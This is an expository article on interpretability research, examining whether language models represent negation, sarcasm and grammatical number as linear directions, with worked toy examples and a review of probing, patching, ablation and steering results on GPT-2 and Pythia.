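# Negation, sarcasm and plurality as hard cases for linear representations in language models

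## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept as a direction?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The model learns how to compute these numbers during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. This work is called interpretability, and much of it assumes that a concept, such as how favourable a passage is, corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If so, a researcher can measure the concept by checking how far a list of numbers extends along the direction, and can alter it by moving the list further along. Negation, sarcasm and plurality are hard to fit to this assumption for different reasons. "Not" changes the meaning of other words, sarcasm gives the same words a different meaning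 in a different context, and plurality covers several kinds of information that come with particular words.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, using weights that the model computes afresh for every input. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at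 a given token and layer is an activation. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "good" can reflect a "not" that comes before it but not one that comes after. Results therefore depend on which token, as well as which layer, a researcher takes the activation from.

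Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and represents valence, meaning how positive or negative an expression is, as the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the activation at "wonderful" is (4, 3), its projection onto *v* is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. An activation of (−2, −4) at "dreadful" gives −4.4. An activation of (4, −3) at "Tuesday" is as long as the one at "wonderful", but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it is at right angles to *v*. Since projection onto *v* ignores any part of an activation at right angles to *v*, the same activation can also represent other concepts.

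Neither coordinate is "the valence number" here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the idea of a network spreading a concept over many units goes back to the 1980s. It also describes work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked brackets, quotations and negation. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, such as (1, 0).

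### One hypothesis, three claims

The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode many concepts as directions that linear operations can read and change. The idea goes back to the word vectors of 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The name became common only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that two new papers used it in 2022 and 447 did in 2025.

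The strong version of the hypothesis covers all the concepts a model uses, and known counterexamples have already refuted it. The weak version covers only some concepts and seems hard to refute, since any failure can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify its model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept alone can determine how well a linear classifier does. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

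Even a claim that names all four can mean different things. *I Predict Therefore I Am (2025)* lists offsets between paired inputs, steering and linear probing side by side as evidence for the one hypothesis, which is common practice. Three claims deserve separate treatment:

- A concept can be read linearly: some weighted sum of the entries of an activation recovers it.
- It can be changed by addition: adding a vector to the activation shifts the model's output as a change in the concept would.
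- One dimension is enough: a single direction carries the whole concept.

Being able to read a concept from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to change it, because the two tasks require different mathematical objects. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) illustrate the difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* with a change of coordinates. If the first coordinate of every activation is doubled, a vector that leads from one activation to another must double its first entry, but a set of weights that reads a concept must halve its first entry to keep its score the same. A computer stores both as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues, who work with counterfactual word pairs, proved that the two coincide under a suitable measure of angle and length. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer,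 whereas most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the network.

The claim about one dimension can fail while the other two hold. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models place the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further round, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so projection onto the first axis gives 0.62 for both. Another axis would separate those two days, but no single axis preserves the cycle, because days arranged along a line would have a first and a last. Engels and colleagues still call the representation linear in one sense, even though it needs two dimensions, because the circle lies within a plane, which is a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart).

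Finding a shape in activation space also doesn't establish how the model uses it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in small equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous range.

### Ways of finding a direction

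Most methods start from two sets of activations, taken at the same layer and at comparable tokens, one from positive texts and one from negative texts, say. The simplest takes the average of each set and subtracts:

*v* = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations).

The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts that express the concept minus the average activation on texts that don't. It requires no fitting, but it captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, including unintended differences. If the texts that express the concept happen to be longer, the vector also reflects length.

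A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations by a weighted sum. The usual kind is logistic regression, which computes

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*))),

where *a* is the activation and *w*·*a* the sum of products from the example above. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and *w*, scaled to length 1, serves as the direction. Probes are simple for a reason. A powerful classifier might learn the property from its own training labels and find patterns that the model never organised in any useful way. Millière describes a control for this by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same probe on shuffled labels. Only a wide gap between the real and the shuffled score counts in the probe's favour.

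Researchers can also find a direction without labels by taking the first principal component, which is the direction along which the pooled activations vary most. Whether this direction matches the concept they want depends on what else varies. When Gupta and colleagues fed a model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the first component mostly tracked the clock time, and the weekdays appeared only in the second and third components.

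Distributed alignment search differs from all of these in that it uses the model's output to find the direction. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's projection onto *v* with that of the source:

new activation = *a*(base) + [(*a*(source) − *a*(base))·*v*] *v*.

With "wonderful" as the base and "dreadful" as the source, the projection drops from 4.8 to −4.4, and (4, 3) becomes (−1.52, −4.36). The component perpendicular to *v* doesn't change. Training adjusts *v* until the swap makes the model produce the output that fits the source. Because the direction is trained to work on these pairs, only new inputs can test it. The method extends to subspaces of several dimensions, but the researcher has to choose the number of dimensions in advance. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023)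 used all four methods to find a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia.

A sparse autoencoder starts from no particular concept. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, training minimises

‖*a* − *D*·ReLU(*E*·*a*)‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The matrix *E* turns the activation into feature strengths, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and the columns of *D* are the feature directions used to reconstruct the activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active to guess what it encodes.

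### Readable information and used information

A probe that scores well shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb or the number of the subject (singular or plural), with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. A plausible reason is that a network that gives different words different vectors already separates "key" from "keys", and nothing in training removes a distinction just because the task doesn't use it.

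A single probe can also combine features that the model uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features once by their alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term "dead weight" for a direction that a probe weights heavily but the network does not use.

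To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with the computation, and there are three standard ways to do it.

Activation patching replaces part of the model's activations on one input with the corresponding part from another. If a patch from "This movie was terrible" into "This movie was great" makes the model predict a hostile continuation, the patched part contributes to the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences. A patch can replace a whole activation or only its projection onto a direction, as in the swap above.

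Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity and measures how much worse the model performs. The researcher can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or delete one direction by subtracting the vector's projection onto it. For "wonderful", subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 3) leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose projection onto *v* is zero. A small drop in performance is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

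Steering adds a vector to activations while the model runs. Adding 10 × *v* to "dreadful" moves it from (−2, −4) to (4, 4) and raises its projection onto *v* from −4.4 to 5.6. Large additions can push an activation far outside the range the model normally produces, and a change in output is then weak evidence about ordinary processing. Even when a modest addition changes the output, it shows only that the vector can affect the output, not that the model relies on it.

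All three need a comparison with random interventions of the same size, because any damage to a model can change its answers. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found that probes could use eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models to classify tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. Yet removing the space that those directions span lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than matched removals of random directions did.

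### Contrastive pairs, valence and polarity

A contrastive pair is two inputs made to differ in one property so that a researcher can compare their activations. *When Language Representations Interact (2026)* explains that if the property has a linear representation, the difference vectors from many such pairs should be roughly parallel.

For negation, a pair might be "The film was good" and "The film was not good". The two sentences differ in polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Many papers on sentiment use "polarity" to mean positive or negative feeling, which is confusing here, so "valence" is the safer word for feeling. For example, "The film was not bad" is negated in polarity but mildly positive in valence.

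A pair for sarcasm keeps the crucial words and changes the sentence before them, as in "The train came on time. Great service." and "The train came three hours late. Great service." The literal valence of "Great service" is positive in both cases, but its intended valence is negative in the second.

For plurality, "The key is on the table" and "The keys are on the table" differ in grammatical number. Two words change because English verbs must agree with their subjects in number. The difference between the model's representations at "key" and "keys" therefore concerns the noun's own marking, while the difference at "is" and "are" concerns a verb form determined by the subject.

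## Why would negation, sarcasm and plurality not fit a single direction?

Suppose that "good" sits at +2 on a valence axis, "bad" at −2, "not good" at −1 and "not bad" at +0.5. The values are invented, but they roughly follow ordinary usage: "not good" is a milder criticism than "bad", and "not bad" is faint praise. Now suppose that a model represents "not" as one fixed vector *n*, which it adds to the activation of the word that follows. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections,

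*v*·(*a* + *n*) = *v*·*a* + *v*·*n*,

so "not" would move every word by the same amount, *v*·*n*. But "good" needs a shift of −3 and "bad" needs a shift of +2.5. The least-squares compromise is their average, −0.25, which would put "not good" at +1.75 and "not bad" at −2.25. "Not" would then do almost nothing.

*Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (Hénot-Mortier, 2024) raises the same difficulty in a different way. If a phrase's vector is the average of its words' vectors, with "good" at +2 and "bad" at −2, then "not" must be at −6 for "not good" to land on "bad", but at +6 for "not bad" to land on "good". BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, could in principle give "not" a different vector for each adjective. A model that reads only from left to right processes "not" before it sees the adjective, so any adjustment has to happen at the adjective or later. The models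 in the study, including BERT and GPT-2, did not meet the requirement that the average land on the opposite adjective.

Adding up the separate contributions of words works better for facts than for negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to the answer "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" doesn't favour any particular answer, because it can apply to any concept.

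A model may still well have a direction for polarity ("this is negated") without having one for what negation does to "good". The argument concerns valence at the point where the model adds the vector, and a vector added at an early layer can still switch negation on if later layers compute its effect on the adjective. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that in each of three models, the direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature adds or removes negation in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The Gemma-3-4B feature is active mainly on negation words, and the Llama-3.1-8B feature on the words in a negated context.

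### Reversing, shrinking and removing

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, can have an effect that depends on the activation. The simplest candidate is the reflection *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and *vv*ᵀ projects onto *v*. It maps an activation *a* to *a* − 2(*v*·*a*)*v*. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) at "wonderful" becomes (−1.76, −4.68), and its projection onto *v* goes from 4.8 to −4.8. The part of the activation perpendicular to *v* stays the same.

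An exact reversal is too strong, though. It makes "not good" as negative as "bad", and it turns "not excellent" into "terrible".

Some of the earliest vector accounts of negation came from document search, before transformers. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) dealt with queries such as "web NOT internet", which someone interested in spiders might enter. The method subtracts from the "web" vector its projection onto the "internet" vector. This is the same calculation as ablating a direction, and it suits a search engine, which only has to leave out unwanted documents. But applied to valence, it would place "not good" and "not bad" together at zero. It also defines only "A NOT B", and not "not B" alone, because it needs a vector to subtract from.

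Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, wanted an account of "not B". They divide a word's vector into a domain part *d* and a value part *u*. "Blue" and "red" share a domain, colour, and differ in value. Negation keeps the domain and reverses and shrinks the value:

(*d*, *u*) → (*d*, −μ*u*), with μ between 0 and 1.

A representation of negation should keep "not blue" about colour and make "not bad" positive but weaker than "good". In one derivation from these requirements, "not" has a zero vector and consists entirely of a matrix that acts on other words.

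They then tried and failed to fit this into a neural model of the time, in which every word has a vector and a matrix, and a phrase's matrix is the sum of its words' matrices. A phrase like "not blue" should combine with "car" just as "blue" does, so the matrix of "not" must add nothing to the phrase's matrix. But a matrix of zeros cannot reverse anything. They fixed this by adding a parameter that stops the matrix of "not" from passing into the phrase, so that a car that is not blue is still a car. The paper is pure theory, and Hermann and colleagues removed the model's nonlinear steps, so their impossibility result doesn't carry over to transformers. Their requirements for "not" are still a useful standard, though.

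Double negation is a good test of these accounts. Hermann and colleagues expect "not not good" to be near the middle of the scale. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), following the linguist Laurence Horn, also holds that two negations do not always cancel. The table applies each account to the invented values, with "excellent" at +4. The additive account uses the shift that suits "good".

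| Effect of "not" on valence *p* | not good | not bad | not not good | not excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | −1 | +0.5 | near 0 | 0 to +1 |
| Add a fixed vector: *p* − 3 | −1 | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| Remove valence: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflect: −*p* | −2 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| Reverse and halve: −0.5*p* | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Reverse, shrink and shift: −0.375*p* − 0.25 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.75 |

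Adding the same negation vector twice makes "not not good" worse than "bad", whereas reflecting twice returns "good". *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) represents each word as a matrix *N* and its negation as *I* − *N*, so double negation also returns the original word, because *I* − (*I* − *N*) = *N*.

Halving works better, but it treats "good" and "bad" alike, whereas people interpret "not good" and "not bad" differently. Hénot-Mortier describes a well-known asymmetry: "He is not tall" suggests that he is fairly short, whereas "He is not short" suggests much less strongly that he is fairly tall. The linguist Manfred Krifka explains this by treating "short" as containing a hidden negation. "Not short" then has two negations, and a speaker who chooses it over the simpler "tall" probably means something different. In the invented values, "not" keeps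 half the strength of "good" and a quarter of the strength of "bad".

Adding a constant shift to the reversal fixes this, but "not excellent" still comes out worse than "not good". Someone who calls a meal "not excellent" usually leaves open that it was good. No straight-line rule on the valence axis can send +2 to −1, +4 to at least 0 and −2 to +0.5, because the output would have to fall and then rise as the input increases.

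A nonlinear step can make "not" shift different adjectives by different amounts. Let *g* be 1 when the adjective is "good" and 0 otherwise, and let *n* now be 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise. A unit in a feed-forward network that computes ReLU(*g* + *n* − 1) gives 1 only when both are present, and it can then add −3*v* to the activation. A second unit can add +2.5*v* for "not" with "bad". This works for any adjective but requires a separate unit for each word or group of words. A linear solution is also possible if the map uses more than valence. "Excellent" and "good" presumably differ along other directions, such as intensity, and a matrix that uses those directions could treat the two words differently.

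### Reading whether two features match

The difficulty remains even if we ignore degree and ask only whether a phrase is positive. Let *x* be +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one, and let *y* be +1 in an affirmative phrase and −1 in a negated one. The phrase is positive when *x* and *y* match, as in "good" (1, 1) and "not bad" (−1, −1), and negative when they differ, as in "not good" (1, −1) and "bad" (−1, 1). Logicians call the condition that two yes/no features differ "exclusive or" (XOR).

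The four phrases form a square with the positive ones at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the negative ones. A separating line would need a score *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b* that is above zero at both positive corners and below zero at both negative ones. But the scores of the two positive corners add up to 2*b*, and so do those of the two negative corners, so *b* would have to be both above and below zero. A line can classify at most three corners correctly, which is 75 per cent accuracy if the four kinds of phrase are equally common.

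A third coordinate that holds the product *xy* solves the problem. It is +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for the other two phrases, so a probe can read the answer from that coordinate alone. The model has to compute the product, which ordinary parts of a transformer can do. Suppose that word valence and polarity both write to the same axis, and that another coordinate is always 1. The activations are then (2, 1) for "good", (−2, 1) for "not bad" and (0, 1) for the two negative phrases. Transformers regularly apply layer normalisation, which in its simplest form divides a vector by its length. The constant coordinate becomes 0.45 for the positive phrases and stays at 1 for the negative ones, so a line can now separate them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) similarly proves that, in a toy model where truth depends on a match, a linear separator exists only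 after normalisation.

A successful XOR probe doesn't show that the model computed the XOR for a purpose. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reported that probes could often recover the XOR of features that the model had no apparent reason to combine. One commenter on the post proposed that interference is enough to explain this. If a model represents one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe can detect the small systematic difference. Another commenter thought that negation might be an exception, since a model could need to combine a feature with the presence of "not". A partial replication prefixed "Alice" or "Bob" to Amazon reviews and probed for the XOR of name and sentiment. Its probes scored above 90 per cent on each feature separately but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, which is no better than classifying three of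 the four combinations of name and sentiment correctly.

Training data also affects which feature a probe learns. In affirmative sentences *y* is always +1, so *x* and *xy* are identical, and the labels fit the word's valence and the phrase's valence equally well. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the probe to learn the word's valence. In its toy model, reading the XOR takes considerably larger weights than reading a basic feature, and standard training penalises large weights. A probe trained only on affirmative reviews would then classify "not good" as positive. Probes for truth have a similar ambiguity with negated statements.

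### When a feature has more than one dimension

Needing three coordinates does not make the valence of negated phrases a multi-dimensional feature in the strict sense. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into cases that never occur together, such as dog breeds with a separate direction for each. A feature that allows neither split is irreducible.

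On the flat square, word valence and polarity are two independent one-dimensional features, provided that "not" is equally common with positive and negative words. Adding the product of the two features puts the four phrases at the corners of a tetrahedron, which is also the shape that four separate categories form. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the geometry alone whether a model multiplies two features or has one direction for each kind of phrase.

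The weekday circle doesn't split up in this way, and some models use it. Engels and colleagues gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems.

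### Sarcasm: the same words with another meaning

A negated sentence contains a word that marks the reversal, but a sarcastic remark may not. In "The train came three hours late. Great service.", only the first sentence shows that the second is sarcastic. Any calculation that uses only the words "Great service" must give the same result whether the train was late or punctual, so a transformer can only distinguish the two cases through attention to the earlier sentence.

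A model could use separate directions for literal and intended valence, so that the remark has the values (+2, +2) after the punctual train and (+2, −2) after the late one. Or it could use one valence direction and let the context change the value from +2 to −2, but then the literal valence would no longer be readable along that direction. Separate directions seem more useful for predicting text, because the literal valence helps to predict how a sarcastic speaker will continue and the intended valence helps to predict how a listener will reply.

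Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Compositionality*, treated sarcasm as a relation between a word and its context. They compared "I love going to the dentist" with "I love strawberry ice cream", using fixed word vectors, so "love" had the same vector in both. For each sentence, they found the few directions along which the vectors of the other content words vary most, then measured the distance from "love" to the subspace that these directions span. This distance tends to be larger for sarcastic uses than for literal ones. The same test also detects idioms and metaphors, so a large distance suggests that a word is not literal but does not show that its valence has reversed.

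In simple examples, the intended valence of a remark follows the situation. Late trains are bad, so the remark is a complaint. A probe could get every such case right from the valence of the first sentence, even if the model had no representation of sarcasm. Detecting sarcasm itself is harder because it depends on whether the words match the situation, which is XOR again. A mismatch suggests sarcasm but doesn't prove it, since "The train came three hours late. The staff were lovely, though" is probably sincere.

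### Plurality: a simple feature that belongs to a particular word

Grammatical number seems ideally suited to a single direction because English nouns are singular or plural, the marking is frequent, and neither "not" nor a sarcastic tone reverses it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared how well linear probes and small neural networks read inflection (grammatical forms such as plurals and tenses). It scored both by how much better they did than on a control task. The neural networks rarely scored higher than the linear probes in English, Chinese, German, French or Russian, but sometimes did in Turkish.

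Plurality is harder to represent with a single direction when a sentence has two nouns. Suppose plural is +1 and singular is −1. "The key to the cabinets" needs "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are". If attention averaged the two nouns' values at the position before the verb, the result would be 0 for both sentences, and the model could not choose between "is" and "are". The model has to take the value mainly from the subject, or store the subject's number and the other noun's number in separate directions. A single plural direction can still work at each noun if another part of the model tracks which noun is the subject.

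Grammatical number appears on verbs, pronouns and words such as "these" as well as on nouns. The ending *-s* usually marks a plural noun ("keys") but a singular verb ("walks"). A direction that separates "key" from "keys" might therefore represent number, the ending, or something specific to nouns.

Grammatical number can also differ from the number of things referred to. "Scissors" is grammatically plural even for one pair, while "furniture" is singular even for a roomful. Some languages have more than two grammatical numbers, such as Slovene, which has a dual form for exactly two. A model could place singular, dual and plural in order along one line or at the corners of a triangle, and only the line would fit a single direction.

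### Predictions that experiments can check

For negation, a researcher can subtract the activation at "good" in "The film was good" from the activation at "good" in "The film was not good", and repeat this for many adjectives. If negation adds a fixed vector, the shift in valence should be the same every time. If it reverses valence, positive and negative words should shift in opposite directions, and "excellent" should shift more than "good". Averaging the differences over positive and negative words would hide a reversal, because the opposite shifts would mostly cancel. The layer matters too, since a model might add a constant marker for "not" in early layers and reverse the valence in later ones.

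If one matrix describes "not", then a matrix fitted on some adjectives should also work on adjectives it has never seen. Success on the fitted adjectives is weak evidence, because a matrix with enough dimensions can fit almost any list of words. If a model stores the product of word valence and polarity in its own coordinate, ablating that coordinate should make the model treat "not good" as praise while valence and polarity remain readable. Zhou and colleagues set out two further hypotheses, suppression and construction. Under suppression, a model that reads "an animal that is not an amphibian" promotes animals in general and suppresses amphibians. Under construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then promotes answers such as "mammal".

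A small shift in an activation may not reflect the meaning of the added words, so experiments need a control. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time moved a weekday's activation round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the clock time did. A study of "not" should therefore compare its effect with that of a word such as "also" in the same position.

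If a model represents literal and intended valence along separate directions, then in sarcastic praise after a late train, literal valence should stay positive while intended valence turns negative, and changing one should not affect the other. If the model uses a single direction that follows the context, the literal value should fade as the intended one appears. The test set should include sincere praise after bad events, so that a probe can't succeed using the situation alone.

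If a model represents plurality with one shared direction, a probe trained on nouns should also work on verbs and pronouns. Reversing the number at "key" in "The key to the cabinets" should change the verb, while the same change at "cabinets" should not. "Scissors" (grammatically plural, but often one object) and "furniture" (grammatically singular, but often several objects) can then show whether the direction follows the grammar or the number of objects.

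## Does "not" reverse a model's sentiment direction?

In GPT-2 small, "not" usually flips the sign of a word's valence, but the size of the change depends heavily on how researchers measure valence. The evidence comes from 27 sentences that Tigges and colleagues tested in 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on a large current model. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the study with more models. Most of the work concerns text without negation, but the negation test relies on a direction that came from such text.

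### A direction from template reviews

The training texts all follow one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". The model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". There are 85 adjectives, 55 of them for training, and 8 verbs. No review contains "not", so each word has the same valence as its phrase, and the two cannot be told apart from the labels.

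Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in each layer's activations at the adjective. They used the four methods described earlier and a fifth, k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the difference between the cluster centres as the direction.

They regard the five results as noisy approximations of a single direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between them range from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction scores 0.02 at most. But a cosine of 0.73 is an angle of 43 degrees, and the directions agree less in some other models. In StableLM-3B, the cosine between the k-means direction and the one from distributed alignment search is 0.30, an angle of 73 degrees.

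The k-means direction was fitted only to adjectives but transfers well to some new words. In GPT-2 small, it separates positive from negative verbs perfectly at every layer except the first and last. With adverbs in a different template, it reaches 84 per cent accuracy at its best layer. In ordinary web text, the tokens with the most extreme projections mostly have the predicted valence. GPT-4's labels matched 78 to 89 per cent of these classifications, depending on the method.

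To test whether the direction affects the output, Tigges and colleagues swapped projections between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b. They used template reviews and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people rated how positive or negative every phrase was. They kept only phrases that the model already classified correctly. The table gives the share of predictions that switched between positive and negative, at the best layer for each method.

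| Direction swapped | Template reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, 1 dimension | 100% | 53.5% |
| Distributed alignment search, 2 dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| Distributed alignment search, 3 dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
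| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Flipping half of the Treebank predictions is a good result for a direction learned from one template and swapped at a single layer, but only the method that trains on the model's output achieves it. The other four directions distinguish valence well but have much less influence on the model's predictions for natural text.

The extra dimensions make the results worse. Tigges and colleagues take this as support for the view that different sentiment tasks share a one-dimensional feature, but it does not show that valence in natural text has only one dimension.

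One dimension was enough to flip all of the training reviews, so a second could have captured little except quirks of the template. Training on this data could not have produced a dimension that matters only when a sentence contains "not".

Even within the template, the direction does not carry everything. In GPT-2 small, swapping it at the adjective and the verb flipped 58 per cent of predictions, while swapping everything that the relevant attention heads read there flipped 97 per cent. (Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights.)

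Removing the direction shows that the model relies on it. When Tigges and colleagues ablated it at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, accuracy on Treebank sentences fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On longer IMDB film reviews, it fell from 100 to 57 per cent. Ablating random directions changed accuracy on the Treebank sentences by less than one point.

### Valence stored at punctuation

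Ablating the direction at commas alone produced nearly half of that loss, lowering accuracy on the Treebank sentences to 82 per cent. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered it to 81 per cent, so almost all the information the model uses from commas for this task seems to lie along that one direction.

The model collects valence at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, full stops and some nouns, and reads it from there later. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. They studied it with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Each story ends with an invitation and the words "Jack feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". They replaced the values that attention reads at certain positions with those from a story in which the preferences were swapped,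 and held the attention weights fixed so that the model kept reading from the same places.

Replacing the words before the comma reduced Pythia-2.8b's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent. Replacing only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37 per cent, and replacing everything reduced it by 75 per cent. The balance varies between models. In Mistral-7B, replacing the punctuation reduced the preference by 100 per cent, and replacing the words before it reduced it by only 16 per cent. In Qwen-7B, the reductions were 36 per cent for punctuation and 32 per cent for the words before it.

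Replacing the full stops also had a larger relative effect when irrelevant text followed each preference. The effect rose from 0.29 times that of replacing the words, with no irrelevant text, to 1.15 times with 22 irrelevant tokens.

The activation at a comma after "not good" can summarise the whole phrase, and later layers may use that summary more than the activation at "good". A test that measures valence only at the adjective could therefore miss a reversal that happens at the comma.

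### Twenty-seven negated sentences

Tigges and colleagues test negation by measuring valence at the negated word, in phrases such as "You never fail", "Don't doubt it" and "I don't like you". In the first layers of GPT-2 small, "fail" and "doubt" project onto the negative side of the valence direction and "like" projects onto the positive side. A few layers later, all three words have switched sides. A fixed vector for "not" would have moved them all toward the same side.

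They then compared valence after layers 1 and 10 in 27 similar examples. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Method | Words that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 (100%) | 86% |
| Distributed alignment search | 26 (96%) | 107% |
| k-means | 26 (96%) | 69% |
| Difference-in-means | 24 (89%) | 45% |
| First principal component | 21 (78%) | 44% |

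The 2024 version reports only the first three rows, which cover the three methods in its main text. It defines the size of a flip relative to the word's initial valence, whereas the 2023 version centres it on the average activation. The figures for those rows are the same in both versions. A flip of 100 per cent probably means that a word ends up as far on the other side of zero as it began. If the figure were the total distance moved, a word would need more than 100 per cent just to cross zero, and most of the medians are lower than that.

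On this reading, a word that starts at −2 typically ends at about +1.4 by the k-means direction, +0.9 by difference-in-means and +2.1 by distributed alignment search. The first two results look like reversal with weakening, and the third like full reversal. All five methods were applied to the same words in the same model, so the disagreement comes from the directions rather than the negation.

For example, suppose the activation at "doubt" changes from (−4, −1) to (4, −3). Along the direction (1, 0), its valence goes from −4 to 4, a complete reversal. Along (0.8, 0.6), it goes from −3.8 to 1.4, a reversal of only 37 per cent. The cosine between these two directions is 0.8, the same as between the direction from distributed alignment search, which gave a flip size of 107 per cent, and the first principal component, which gave 44 per cent.

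The results from logistic regression and difference-in-means are harder to reconcile. Their directions in GPT-2's first layer are only about 8 degrees apart, but their flip sizes are 86 and 45 per cent. This may be because the activations have a very large component unrelated to valence, so even a slight tilt picks up a lot of it. Khan and colleagues found such a component in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a single direction accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variance across neutral texts. After they removed it, the cosine between their emotion-based valence direction and one derived from labelled tweets rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

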